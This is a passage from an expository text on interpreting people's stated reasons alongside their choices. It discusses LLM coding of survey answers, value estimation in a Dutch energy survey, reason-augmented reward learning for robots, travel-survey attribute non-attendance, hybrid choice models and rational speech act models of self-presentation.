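The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo, all from 2024. None of them coded answers well enough to satisfy the researchers when given only the list of categories, or the list with definitions or examples. The researchers then fine-tuned only GPT-4o, training it further on answers that humans had coded, and its coding became good enough. Without fine-tuning, the models recognised some reasons better than others, which distorted how common each reason seemed to be. Newer models may well do better, but nobody would have noticed these distortions without the human codes.

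The German answers were fairly easy to code because each line usually contained one reason. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to detect five values in longer answers from a Dutch survey. It scored 0.64 on F1, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels it found.

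Coders also fill gaps. Suppose the researcher says only that staying late "seemed nice". She could mean almost anything, but a coder may label the answer as company, because company is what people usually find nice about an evening. The label then contains the coder's theory of why people stay late, on top of any error in her own answer. If $\ell$ is the label, its probability is

$$P(\ell \mid w, b) = \sum_r P(\ell \mid r)\,P(r \mid w, b),$$

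where the sum covers every answer she might have given.

In the earlier example, the probability that she would say she stayed for the company was 20% if curiosity moved her, 60% if company did and 30% if a mixture of motives did. Hearing her say it lowered the predicted chance of her staying without colleagues from 54% to 45%. Suppose that half of the answers that don't mention company are vague, and that the coder labels every vague one as company. The probability of that label is then 60%, 80% or 65%, in the same order, and the prediction falls only to 52%. Someone who mistook the label for her actual words would still predict 45%.

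High agreement between coders doesn't rule out this kind of error, since two people with the same theory will fill gaps in the same way, and two copies of a language model almost certainly will. The problem gets worse if the coder knows what the person did, because the label may then reflect the behaviour, and the method will count the same evidence twice. It is safer to hide the choices from the coder and to allow "unclear" as a label.

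### Points and reasons in a Dutch municipality

In April and May 2020, the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked citizens what they found important for its energy policy. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six options. They could also explain their points, and 876 of them wrote 3,229 explanations. Four annotators found 18 values in these explanations, and Liscio and colleagues used the five most common. A value here is a standard that people use to justify their choices, such as cost-effectiveness, so each value is a candidate motive.

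The researchers built a matrix to connect the values to the options. An entry is 1 if at least 20 explanations for an option mentioned the value, and 0 otherwise. Every participant starts with the same matrix, shown here with the points of an imaginary participant from the paper.

| | Municipality leads | Residents do it themselves | Market decides | A few large sites | Energy storage | Major energy supplier | Score |
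|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points given | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 | |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

A value's score is the sum of the points given to the options it supports. For cooperation, this is 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 80. Ranked by points alone, her values are, in order, cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature and landscape, leadership and self-determination.

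Cost-effectiveness supports every option, so it scores 100 and ranks first or joint first for every participant, whatever they choose. The matrix comes from what people wrote, so even this ranking uses reports, though mostly other people's.

Liscio and colleagues compared five rules for estimating a person's ranking.

| Rule | How it ranks the values |
|---|---|
| Choices only | By their scores, as above |
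| Reasons only | By how many of the person's explanations mention them |
| Tie-breaking | By their scores, except that a value she mentions goes ahead of an equally scored one she doesn't |
| Reasons over choices | By new scores, after removing from an option any value that outranks the one she mentioned but that she left out |
| Comparing reasons | By new scores, after removing a value from one option if she mentioned it only for another, and a different value in its place |

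Suppose our participant explains her 30 points for the market by writing that companies and residents should work together, which a coder labels as cooperation. Because she did not mention cost-effectiveness, which ranks above cooperation, the reasons-over-choices rule changes its entry under "Market decides" from 1 to 0. Its score falls from 100 to 70, level with nature and landscape, and cooperation takes first place with 80. She didn't mention leadership either, but it keeps its 1 because it already ranked below cooperation. The size of the change depends on the 30 points she gave the option, not on how strongly she expressed herself.

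The tie-breaking rule would not have changed her original ranking because no two scores in it are equal. To illustrate comparing reasons, suppose instead that she mentions only leadership when explaining her points for the municipality, and only self-determination when explaining her points for the residents. Comparing reasons then removes self-determination from the municipality option and leadership from the residents option. Leadership drops to 40 and self-determination to 20, but the ranking stays the same. The researchers also tested a combination that compares reasons, then puts reasons over choices, and finally breaks ties.

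### When someone leaves a value out

The rules that change the matrix assume that a value the person didn't mention was irrelevant to her choice of that option. Liscio and colleagues base this on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deliberating. They argue that if a value influenced a choice, we should expect to find it in the explanation. But someone may weigh the cost carefully and then write only about the landscape, because she takes it for granted that everyone cares about cost.

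Schuman and Presser's survey about raising children suggests that not mentioning a view can be weak evidence of not holding it. When given a list, 62% of people chose "to think for themselves", but only 5% volunteered it in an open answer. If 62% really held that view, then 57 of every 95 people who didn't mention it held it anyway, or 60%. Not mentioning it would then lower the probability that someone held it from 62% to 60%, while the energy rules would treat the view as irrelevant to that person. The gap between holding a view and mentioning it may be smaller in the energy survey, where people explained several choices, but lowering the probability to zero is hard to justify.

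The rules also can't add anything to the matrix. Under the combined rule, the number of 1s in a participant's matrix fell from 21 to about 16 on average. For example, only eight of the annotated explanations supported concentrating energy generation at a few large sites for the sake of self-determination. That is below the threshold of 20, so a participant who gives this reason gets no points for self-determination, and the reasons-over-choices rule only removes other values. This is a drawback for a method meant to identify what is distinctive about each person.

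### What the evaluators judged

To test the rules, two evaluators who knew the survey looked at a participant's points and written explanations, without seeing the rules' estimates, and judged which of two values mattered more to that person. They could also say that the values mattered equally or that there was too little information. They made 1,047 judgements, and 766 remained after the researchers discarded the "I do not know" answers.

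Both evaluators answered 269 of the same comparisons and agreed on 122 (45%). Their kappa of 0.247 implies that they would have agreed on about 27% by chance. On the 122 comparisons where they agreed, the combined rule matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as the choices-only rule. The reasons-only and reasons-over-choices rules did about as well as the combined rule, while the rule that compared reasons did slightly worse than the choices-only rule.

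These results show that rules which use a person's explanations can interpret them roughly as human readers do, but not that the explanations were true. If a participant wrote about cooperation to seem public-spirited, the evaluators and the rules would probably both rank cooperation highly. The evaluators also saw participants' points, but nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right or used the rankings to predict later choices. The test therefore mostly measures interpretation of the text, with the points as context.

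The figure of 2.64 also exaggerates the advantage, because the researchers chose pairs of values that the rules ranked differently. It does not describe the rankings as a whole. The choices-only rule was also at a disadvantage whenever the evaluators did not think cost-effectiveness mattered most. The evaluators' disagreement about most pairs is perhaps more informative, because both had the same evidence. Sorting one reason into a category, as the German coders did, is evidently easier than deciding how much each reason mattered.

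### Asking people about the conflicts

Liscio and colleagues also measured how far a person's choices and explanations conflicted. Their measure, the Kemeny distance, adds 2 for each pair of values that two rankings put in opposite order, and 1 for each pair that only one ranking treats as tied. Five values make ten pairs, so the maximum distance is 20, and two unrelated rankings without ties would be 10 apart on average. The rankings from choices alone and from reasons alone were 8.0 apart, so a person's choices were a poor guide to the values she wrote about.

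The researchers proposed resolving these conflicts by asking the participants with the largest conflicts whether the language model had interpreted their explanations correctly, then using the answers to improve the model. In a simulation, existing human labels replaced the participants' answers. The model started with the explanations of 10% of the participants and received those of another 39 at each step.

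Choosing people by how much their stated reasons conflicted with their choices worked no better than choosing them at random or choosing the explanations the model was least certain about. With all three strategies, the model came close to its full-data accuracy once it had been given about 30% of the explanations. One problem was that the people with the largest conflicts had often written very little. If someone mentions only one value, the other four are tied in her reasons-only ranking. That ranking is then far from a ranking by points, even if nothing she wrote contradicts her choices.

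Labeling the reasons more accurately would not have removed most of the conflict between choices and reasons. The distance of 8.0 between them was already based on human labels, and using the trained model's labels instead moved the combined rule's rankings by 1.88 on average, or about one reversed pair. Asking a participant whether she wrote about cooperation can correct a label, but she can truthfully say yes even if cooperation had no effect on her points.

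### Reasons attached to comparisons

People can also teach a robot by watching two clips of it and choosing the one they prefer. The usual model of these choices is the Bradley–Terry model,

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}},$$

where $R$ is the total reward of a clip. This is the logistic choice rule again, applied to the difference between two rewards. A neural network learns a reward function that makes the observed choices probable. But if the robot handles a large red cube in every preferred clip and a small blue one in every other, the network can explain the choices by size or by colour. A reason could tell it which.

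*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. A person compares clips of a robot moving along a corridor with people in it, and may add a written explanation. A language model matches the explanation to a preset list of features and notes whether the person liked each one and whether its value was high or low. The system then finds the part of the preferred clip where the feature was highest or lowest, and adds terms to the training objective that raise or lower the reward there. In one example, the person wrote that the robot "was less close to hitting a human/wall" and moved more slowly. The language model recorded distance to humans and speed but left out the wall, because the list had no feature for walls.

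Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use free text without a list of features. A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and a neural network turns the clip into a vector $\phi$. The method splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

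The reward is the product of $\phi$ with a vector for the task, so it splits into $r_\parallel$ and $r_\perp$ in the same way. In the strict version of the method, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}} + \lambda_{\text{eq}}\,\big(r_\perp(A) - r_\perp(B)\big)^2 + \lambda_{\text{ratio}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ratio}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}}$ is the ordinary loss for the comparison, calculated from $r_\parallel$ alone. Suppose the preferred clip is ahead by 3 in the direction of the stated reason and by 2 in other respects. An ordinary method uses only the total of 5. This one calculates the comparison loss from the 3 and adds a penalty proportional to $2^2 = 4$ for the rest. The last term stops the network from putting nearly all the reward in the direction of the reason. A looser version requires only that the stated reason account for more of the difference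 than everything else does.

To test the method, Hwang and colleagues trained reward functions on simulated tasks in which the size and colour of a cube always went together. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward function still gave a higher reward to the clip with the larger cube. These are the results for training on two tasks, picking up a cube and placing a cube in a bin.

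| Training method | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Comparisons, with reasons as an extra training signal | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| Hwang and colleagues, looser version | 63.3% | 80.7% |
| Hwang and colleagues, strict version | 82.0% | 94.0% |

The extra training signal trains the network to score the preferred clip higher in the direction of the reason, but still lets it use colour. This signal helped very little, so the gain came from restricting what else could explain the choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, the strict version still reached 78.3% on picking. But with four training tasks, it scored lower than the extra signal on pulling a cube, at 86.0% against 91.3%.

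No person supplied any of these reasons. In the cube tasks, a script attached "the cube is larger" to each comparison. In a second set of tasks, the true reward was a sum of known components, such as gripping an object firmly or getting it past a wall. If component $j$ contributed $\Delta_j$ to the preferred clip's advantage, the script chose the corresponding reason with probability

$$P(\text{reason } j) = \frac{e^{\Delta_j}}{\sum_k e^{\Delta_k}}.$$

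For example, if three components contribute 2, 1 and 0, the simulated person cites them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. On a new task with no comparisons of its own, the strict version chose the right clip 66.3% of the time and the looser version 62.7%, compared with 54.7% for training on comparisons alone.

The formula is a very favourable reporting model because it assumes that people notice what influenced them and are most likely to mention whatever influenced them most. The residents of San Marcos instead rated the most effective message as the least motivating. If someone chooses the red cube for its colour but sincerely says that she chose it for its size, the strict version will suppress colour. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy, but the experiments don't test how much error the method can tolerate.

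### Reasons chosen by people

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, did collect reasons from people. For 350 pairs of clips of a simulated off-road robot, a person chose the better one and ticked one or more reasons for it, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". A neural network converts each clip into an internal representation, from which one output predicts the reward and another predicts the ticked reasons. Training minimises

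$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ measures errors in predicting choices and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}}$ errors in predicting reasons. The last term, called regularisation, penalises rewards that are very large or that change abruptly from one moment to the next.

In this method, the stated reasons affect the reward only because the network predicts both from the same representation. If the network has to predict "safe clearance", it will probably represent the distance to obstacles, and the reward can then depend on that distance but doesn't have to. The method of Hwang and colleagues, by contrast, requires the choice to depend on the stated reason.

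Nayak and colleagues added the learned reward to an ordinary reward for reaching the goal, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, and trained the robot on the sum. They then measured how often it reached the goal without a collision. Three annotators also compared its paths without knowing which training method had produced them.

| Trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Annotators' preference, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Annotators' preference, weight 0.2 |
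|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with regularisation | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Annotators judged the robot's paths considerably better when it was trained on reasons as well as choices. But regularisation without reasons did at least as well, and adding reasons to regularisation did not make the paths more popular. At a weight of 0.2, the robot trained with both reached the goal less often than the one trained with regularisation alone, though it kept further from obstacles.

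With so few comparisons, a network trained only on choices can easily learn an erratic reward. The reasons may have helped mainly by making training more stable, which regularisation does with less effort. Attaching the same reasons to the wrong comparisons would show whether their content mattered, but the study had no such control.

### Reasons written by a model that knows the answer

Collecting reasons from people is expensive, so some researchers have a language model write them. In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) started with 80,000 pairs of generated images for which people had recorded a preference but no reason. They showed a large model each pair along with the human choice and asked it to justify that choice. They then gave the same model the justification without the choice and asked it which image the person had preferred. It identified the right image from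 about 72% of the justifications. They trained a smaller model on these justifications to write its own and predict preferences without seeing the human choice.

On one benchmark for edited images, the smaller model correctly predicted people's preferences 80.1% of the time, compared with 62.8% for a model of the same size that learned directly from the large model without this procedure. Part of the difference may come from the human choices, which the procedure passes on to the smaller model through the justifications.

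Whether the justifications are true is a separate question. Wang and colleagues call a justification explanatory if it contains enough information to predict the preference. Writing $x$ for the pair of images, $y$ for the choice and $z$ for the justification, the training procedure aims to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log P(y \mid x, z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x, y)\,\Vert\,P(z \mid x)\big).$$

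The first term is high when the justification makes the choice predictable. The second penalises differences between justifications written with knowledge of the choice and those the smaller model writes without it. Neither term compares the justification with the person's own reason, which nobody recorded. If someone preferred an image for its colours, the justification "the other image has distorted text" can still score well on both terms if the text really is distorted.

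A justification of this kind can't serve as a report in Bayes' rule, because the large model is given only the images and the choice. It is equally likely to write a given justification whatever the person's motive was, so the reporting model $P(r \mid w, b)$ becomes $P(r \mid b)$, which is the same for every set of motive weights and cancels out. The large model's general information about what people like in images may improve the starting probabilities $P(w)$. But like the shared theories that Nisbett and Wilson described, it doesn't help distinguish two people who made the same choice for different reasons.

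### Features and motives

Even an accurate reason may identify only a feature of the chosen option, not the motive for choosing it, as with the size of a home. Someone who says "The cube is larger" might need the larger cube for something she is building, be curious whether the robot can manage the weight, or hope to impress a visitor.

The relationship between features and motives can be written as

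$$\theta_k = \sum_j w_j\,a_{jk},$$

where $\theta_k$ is the weight of feature $k$ in the reward, $w_j$ is the weight of motive $j$, and $a_{jk}$ is how much the feature serves that motive in the current situation. An accurate reason tells the method that $\theta_k$ is large for size and zero for colour. If size serves all three motives equally well, with each $a_{jk}$ equal to 1, a $\theta_k$ of 2 fits any motive weights that add up to 2, much as the ordinary evenings in the laboratory did. When the visitor leaves, size stops serving the wish to impress her, and the feature's weight falls to 0 for the person who had only that motive. It stays at 2 for the person who needs the cube.

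Learning the right feature is valuable because a reward function that depends on colour fails when the colours change. But one that depends on size can also fail if the person stops caring about size, and none of the experiments with cubes or off-road robots includes such a change.

The answers people can choose from often don't include motives. The tick-box options that Nayak and colleagues mention all describe the robot's behaviour, so a person can say that she prefers the robot to keep well away from obstacles, but not whether she fears for the robot or finds close passes unpleasant to watch. If the obstacle is a clump of soft grass, she would still care about the distance only if she dislikes watching close passes.

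The values in the energy survey are usually closer to motives, but "leadership" is an exception. It means that someone takes charge of the energy system, which is a property of a policy. A participant may want this because she would rather the municipality handle it, or because she doubts that her neighbours would act on their own. An interviewer could ask why it matters to her that someone takes charge, but her answer would also need to be coded.

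## How to enter a report in a statistical model

After labelling an answer, analysts have to decide how to use the label in their equations. Suppose the researcher says that company played no part in her staying late. Analysts could take this as fact and set her weight on company to zero, or estimate a separate weight for everyone who answers this way. They could also treat the answer as an indicator, meaning a noisy effect of a hidden quantity, or as something she chose to say to a particular person for a purpose. In the table, $w$ is her weight on the motive, $b$ is her behaviour and $r$ is her answer, which is 1 if she says the motive played no part and 0 if she says it did.

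| The answer is | Equation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | $w = 0$ if $r = 1$ | She knows her weight and reports it truthfully |
| An explanatory variable | $w = (1-r)\,w_{\text{yes}} + r\,w_{\text{no}}$ | Nothing missing from the model affects both her answer and her choices |
| An indicator | $P(b, r) = \int P(b \mid \alpha)\,P(r \mid \alpha)\,g(\alpha)\,d\alpha$ | Only a hidden importance $\alpha$ connects her answer with her choices |
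| An act by a speaker | $P(r \mid w) \propto e^{U(r,\,w)}$ | She tends to give the answer that serves her purposes, and the analyst knows what these are |

The best evidence on whether to treat a report as a fact, an explanatory variable or an indicator comes from travel research, where surveys often ask people which features of a route they ignored.

### Drivers who said they ignored the toll

In a 2004 survey in Sydney, drivers chose 16 times between their current route and two imaginary ones. The routes differed in five attributes: time in free-flowing traffic, time in slow traffic, variability of the journey time, running cost and toll. Afterwards the drivers ticked any attributes they had ignored. Economists call ignoring an attribute non-attendance, and some early studies accepted such reports by setting an attribute's coefficient to zero for anyone who said they had ignored it.

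In *Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies*, Hess and Hensher (2010) checked this practice with 205 of the drivers. For each attribute, they estimated a separate average coefficient for the drivers who said they had ignored it. If the answers were literally true, these coefficients would be zero, apart from sampling error.

| Attribute | Drivers who said they ignored it | Average coefficient, other drivers | Average coefficient, drivers who said they ignored it |
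|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flowing time | 13% | −0.146 | −0.138 |
| Slow time | 16% | −0.168 | −0.098 |
| Running cost | 29% | −0.687 | −0.338 |
| Toll | 9% | −0.915 | −0.337 |
| Variability | 30% | −0.031 | −0.029 |

All five coefficients in the last column differ significantly from zero. Drivers who said they had ignored the toll still avoided tolls, though only about a third as strongly as the others. Drivers who said they had ignored running cost or slow time also gave it less weight than the others did, but those who said they had ignored free-flowing time or variability gave it almost the same weight. Some drivers may have ignored an attribute in a few of the choices, or used "ignored" to mean that they didn't care much.

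Hess and Hensher also tried to infer from the choices alone which attributes each driver had ignored. They counted a driver as ignoring an attribute if her estimated coefficient for it was very uncertain compared with its size. For variability, this method and the drivers' own answers each identified about 30% of the sample, but only 9% of drivers were in both groups, which is what chance would produce. For slow time, the two groups did not overlap. The paper suggests that the choice-based method was more accurate, because the drivers it identified had coefficients indistinguishable from zero. This is weak support, because the method had selected those drivers on that basis, using the same choices.

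Hess (2014), in *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys*, asked 916 British rail passengers to choose between journeys and then to say whether they had ignored seat reservations, wifi or flexible tickets. The survey shows how much is lost by taking these answers literally.

| Use of the answers | Log-likelihood | Value of wifi to those who considered it | Value of wifi to those who said they ignored it |
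|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | −5,685.9 | £2.45 | £2.45 |
| Coefficient set to zero | −5,491.0 | £4.88 | £0 |
| Separate coefficients | −5,465.6 | £5.02 | £1.00 |

The log-likelihood measures how probable the model makes the observed choices, and values closer to zero mean a better fit. Setting coefficients to zero for the attributes passengers said they had ignored fitted the choices much better than discarding their answers did, so even this crude use of the answers was worthwhile. But it still misrepresents many people. About two thirds of the passengers said they had ignored wifi, yet on average these passengers would have paid a pound for it.

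If the analyst fixes a motive's weight at exactly zero because of what the researcher said, no later evidence can change the estimate, even if the researcher goes home early every time her colleagues are away.

### When the answer and the choice have a common cause

Estimating separate coefficients allows for people being wrong about what they ignored. But it treats their answers as given facts that help explain their choices, like age, when the answers have causes of their own. If the model leaves out a cause that also affects their choices, the estimates will be biased, a problem economists call endogeneity.

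Suppose some drivers always take their usual route because it passes their children's school, and the survey doesn't ask about schools. They hardly look at the alternatives, so they tick "ignored" for the toll. If most usual routes have no toll, these drivers will repeatedly turn down toll roads. The model will then estimate a strong aversion to tolls among people who said they ignored them, even though the school explains their choices. Surveying more drivers doesn't help, since a larger sample will contain about the same proportion of these parents.

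Random error in the answers causes a different bias. As with ratings of interest, it makes the difference between groups look smaller than it is. Budziński and Czajkowski (2022), in *Endogeneity and Measurement Bias of the Indicator Variables in Hybrid Choice Models*, measured this in simulations, where they knew the true values. Entering a noisy answer directly in the choice model made the estimated effects of an attitude roughly 30% too small, even when no other variable was missing.

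### A hidden importance behind the answers and the choices

A model can instead treat the answer as something to explain. In a hybrid choice model, a hidden variable affects both what people choose and what they say. *Making use of respondent reported processing information to understand attribute importance* (Hess and Hensher, 2013) applies one to 3,792 choices by 237 drivers from a 2004 Australian survey with the same format. These drivers had also ranked the five attributes by importance.

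The model starts by giving each driver a hidden importance $\alpha$ for every attribute, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability that she says she ignored the attribute is

$$P(\text{ignored} \mid \alpha) = \frac{e^{\kappa+\zeta\alpha}}{1+e^{\kappa+\zeta\alpha}}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how common this answer is, and a negative $\zeta$ means that people to whom the attribute matters more are less likely to give it. A similar formula gives the probability of her ranking.

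The same $\alpha$ then enters the model of her choices, where her coefficient for the attribute is $e^{\lambda\alpha}\beta$. $\beta$ also varies between drivers, for reasons unrelated to their answers. If $\lambda$ is positive, the more important the attribute is to her, the more strongly she responds to it.

For the toll, the estimates were $\kappa = -3.50$, $\zeta = -3.14$ and $\lambda = 0.77$. A driver for whom the toll has average importance has a 3% chance of saying she ignored it. If its importance to her is one standard deviation below average, the chance is 41% and her toll coefficient is 46% of what it would otherwise be. At two standard deviations below, the chance is 94% and the coefficient is 22% of what it would otherwise be. The coefficient never reaches zero, because $e^{\lambda\alpha}$ is always positive, so the model can represent drivers who care very little about the toll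 but not drivers who truly ignored it.

Finally, a single likelihood combines the 16 choices with the answers:

$$L = \iint \left[\prod_{t=1}^{16} P(b_t \mid \beta, \alpha)\right] P(r \mid \alpha)\; h(\beta)\, g(\alpha)\; d\beta\, d\alpha.$$

For each combination of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the formula multiplies the probability of everything the driver chose by the probability of everything she said. It then averages the results over all combinations, because nobody observes $\alpha$ or $\beta$. The estimates are the parameter values that make the data from all 237 drivers most probable.

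### What the shared variable separates

Choices alone could not distinguish $\lambda$ from the variation in $\beta$. The logarithm of a driver's toll coefficient, ignoring its minus sign, is $\lambda\alpha$ plus a normally distributed term, with variance $\sigma^2$, for everything else. The choices can be used to estimate the total variance, $\lambda^2 + \sigma^2$, but not how it divides between the two terms, because every division predicts the same choices.

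The answers help because they depend on $\alpha$ and not on the other term. In a simplified, linear version of the model, suppose the log coefficient has a covariance of 0.4 with one answer and 0.3 with another, and the two answers have a covariance of 0.48. If $\alpha$ is all that connects them, each covariance is the product of two effects of $\alpha$. Apart from sign, the only solution is that $\alpha$ has an effect of 0.5 on the log coefficient and effects of 0.8 and 0.6 on the answers. With a total variance of 1, $\lambda^2$ is then 0.25 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.75. A single answer would not be enough in this linear version, because 0.4 could be 0.5 × 0.8 or 0.8 × 0.5. The drivers' rankings are therefore valuable as a second kind of answer.

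This solution requires fixing the variance of $\alpha$ at 1. Otherwise one could double $\alpha$, halve its effects and predict the same data. It also requires $\alpha$ to be independent of $\beta$, and the answers and choices to be independent once $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed. Someone who ticks "ignored" for everything to finish the survey violates the independence assumptions. Hess and Hensher also assume that a driver's hidden importances for the five attributes are unrelated.

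We can use their estimates to calculate how much of the variation in each log coefficient comes from the hidden importance. Perfect knowledge of $\alpha$ could explain no more than this.

| Attribute | $\lambda$ | Share of variation due to hidden importance |
|---|---|---|
| Toll | 0.77 | 58% |
| Running cost | 0.39 | 18% |
| Free-flowing time | 0.32 | 8% |
| Variability | 0.21 | 2% |
| Slow time | 0.09 | 1% |

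The researchers learned a good deal about how strongly a person responds to tolls by asking about them, but they learned almost nothing from asking about slow traffic. If they had trusted all five answers equally, they would have been badly wrong about most of them.

Drivers who responded more strongly to variability were more likely to say they had ignored it, and ranked it lower. Hess and Hensher suspect that the survey caused this by describing variability as plus or minus a number of minutes, and they put little emphasis on the result. They could detect the reversal only because the survey varied this attribute separately from the others, which let them estimate its weight from the drivers' choices. An analyst can't check the direction of the answers this way if company, curiosity and progress always occur together, as they do on the ordinary evenings in the laboratory.

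### Did the hybrid model do better?

Hess and Hensher compared the hybrid model with one that left out the answers and one that estimated separate coefficients depending on the answers. All three models allowed coefficients to vary between drivers. The table shows how much drivers would pay on average, in Australian dollars, to avoid an hour of each kind of travel time or variability.

| | Answers not used | Separate coefficients | Hybrid model |
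|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 22 | 42 | 46 |
| Log-likelihood | −2,306.9 | −2,281.6 | −3,808.7 |
| Free-flowing time | \$25.87 | \$29.06 | \$22.45 |
| Slow time | \$28.26 | \$27.13 | \$27.39 |
| Variability | \$15.99 | \$25.87 | \$17.55 |

Separate coefficients improved the fit significantly, even allowing for the 20 extra parameters. The hybrid model's log-likelihood covers the answers as well as the choices, so we can't tell from these figures whether the hybrid model explains the choices better.

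The paper prefers the hybrid model because its results are more plausible. Most people would pay more to escape an hour of congestion than an hour on a clear road, but the model with separate coefficients implies the opposite. The hybrid model shows the largest gap in the expected direction. Plausibility is a modest standard, though, and the model without the answers also gave congested time the higher value. A stronger test would have been to predict choices that were not used to fit the model.

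Budziński and Czajkowski show that the hybrid model avoids only part of the risk of endogeneity. Hess and Hensher also say that it avoids this risk, which was a common view at the time. Budziński and Czajkowski simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 people choosing between options that differed in quality and cost. A hidden attitude reduced the weight on quality by 1, and another variable affected both the attitude and the weights. When they left this variable out, a simple hybrid model estimated the attitude's effect as +0.6. The usual version, in which weights also vary at random, gave +0.10. Both estimates had the wrong sign, although the usual version estimated the average weight on quality almost perfectly.

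Letting the attitude correlate with the unexplained variation in the weights brought the estimate back to about −1, as did adding a second hidden variable that affects both answers and choices. For either change to work well, the data should include a variable that influences the attitude but has no direct effect on the choices. Without one, allowing the correlation left some bias, and adding the hidden variable roughly doubled the standard errors. Such a variable may be hard to find for a motive. For example, living alone might make the researcher value company more, but it may also affect her choices directly, because nobody is waiting for her at home.

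How much this bias matters depends on what the estimate is for. Suppose people who are new to the city value company more and are also more willing to say so. A department that wants to predict how strongly someone who gives that answer values company can use this connection, whatever its origin. But the department will misjudge people once the newcomers have settled in, or if it applies the model to a laboratory where nobody is new.

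### Answers chosen for their effect

The hybrid model treats an answer as the effect of a hidden importance, much as a fever is the effect of an infection. But people know that somebody will read their answer, and may choose it with that in mind. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), a paper on how robots can learn from people, offers a general way to interpret such signals. It treats everything a person does to guide a robot as a choice from a set of options.

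Their method needs the set $\mathcal{C}$ of things the person could have done, and a "grounding function" $\psi$ that gives the robot behaviour each option stands for. If $R$ is the person's reward function and $q$ measures how reliably she picks the better option, the probability that she picks $c$ is

$$P(c \mid R, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{q\,R(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{q\,R(\psi(c'))}}.$$

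The same logistic choice rule can model a person's choice of what to say, or whether to press an off switch, just as it models their choice of route. Suppose someone tells a robot, "Do not go into the water". The robot would obey by standing still, but if they had wanted it to stand still, they could have said so. Their choice of words is therefore evidence that they want it to go somewhere else.

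The researcher's explanation may have consequences she cares about, even though it isn't an instruction. Suppose her department will use it to plan her evenings. If she says she stays for the company, it will schedule her with colleagues, and if she says she stays for the project, it will give her priority on the equipment. Someone with a weight of 2 on company and none on the project would gain 2 from the company answer and nothing from the project answer. With $q = 1$, she mentions company 88% of the time, compared with 12% for someone with the opposite weights. Her answer is good evidence of what she wants from future evenings, even if she stayed in the past out of habit.

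Jeon and colleagues warn that the options are often only implicit and the analyst may get them wrong. For example, if the form had no box for curiosity, she did not choose to leave it out. They also combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that the signals are independent given the reward. This assumption is doubtful for explanations, because people may tailor them to what they have just done. The reporting model $P(r \mid w, b)$ includes the behaviour for this reason.

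### The wish to look good

For language, the method of Jeon and colleagues is equivalent to the rational speech act model, in which a speaker chooses words by considering what a listener will conclude from them. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, extended this model to speakers who care about more than being informative. The utility of saying $u$ is

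$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pres}}\,U_{\text{pres}} - C(u).$$

The terms stand for conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, giving the listener a particular impression of the speaker, and the effort of speaking. The weights $\omega$ measure how much each goal matters.

A simplified example shows what such a wish does to the researcher's answer. Her supervisor asks why she stays late, and she can say "the project" or "the company". Suppose that either motive is equally likely, and that a listener who took her words at face value would be 90% sure of the motive she named. Let $P_0(w \mid r)$ be this listener's belief and $v(r)$ the extra benefit she gets from the impression her answer makes. If she chooses answers according to

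$$P(r \mid w) \propto P_0(w \mid r)\,e^{v(r)},$$

then with no concern for impressions she names her real motive 90% of the time. Now suppose that "the project" impresses the supervisor and is worth 2 to her. If she comes for the project, she says so 99% of the time. If she comes for the company, she says "the project" 45% of the time.

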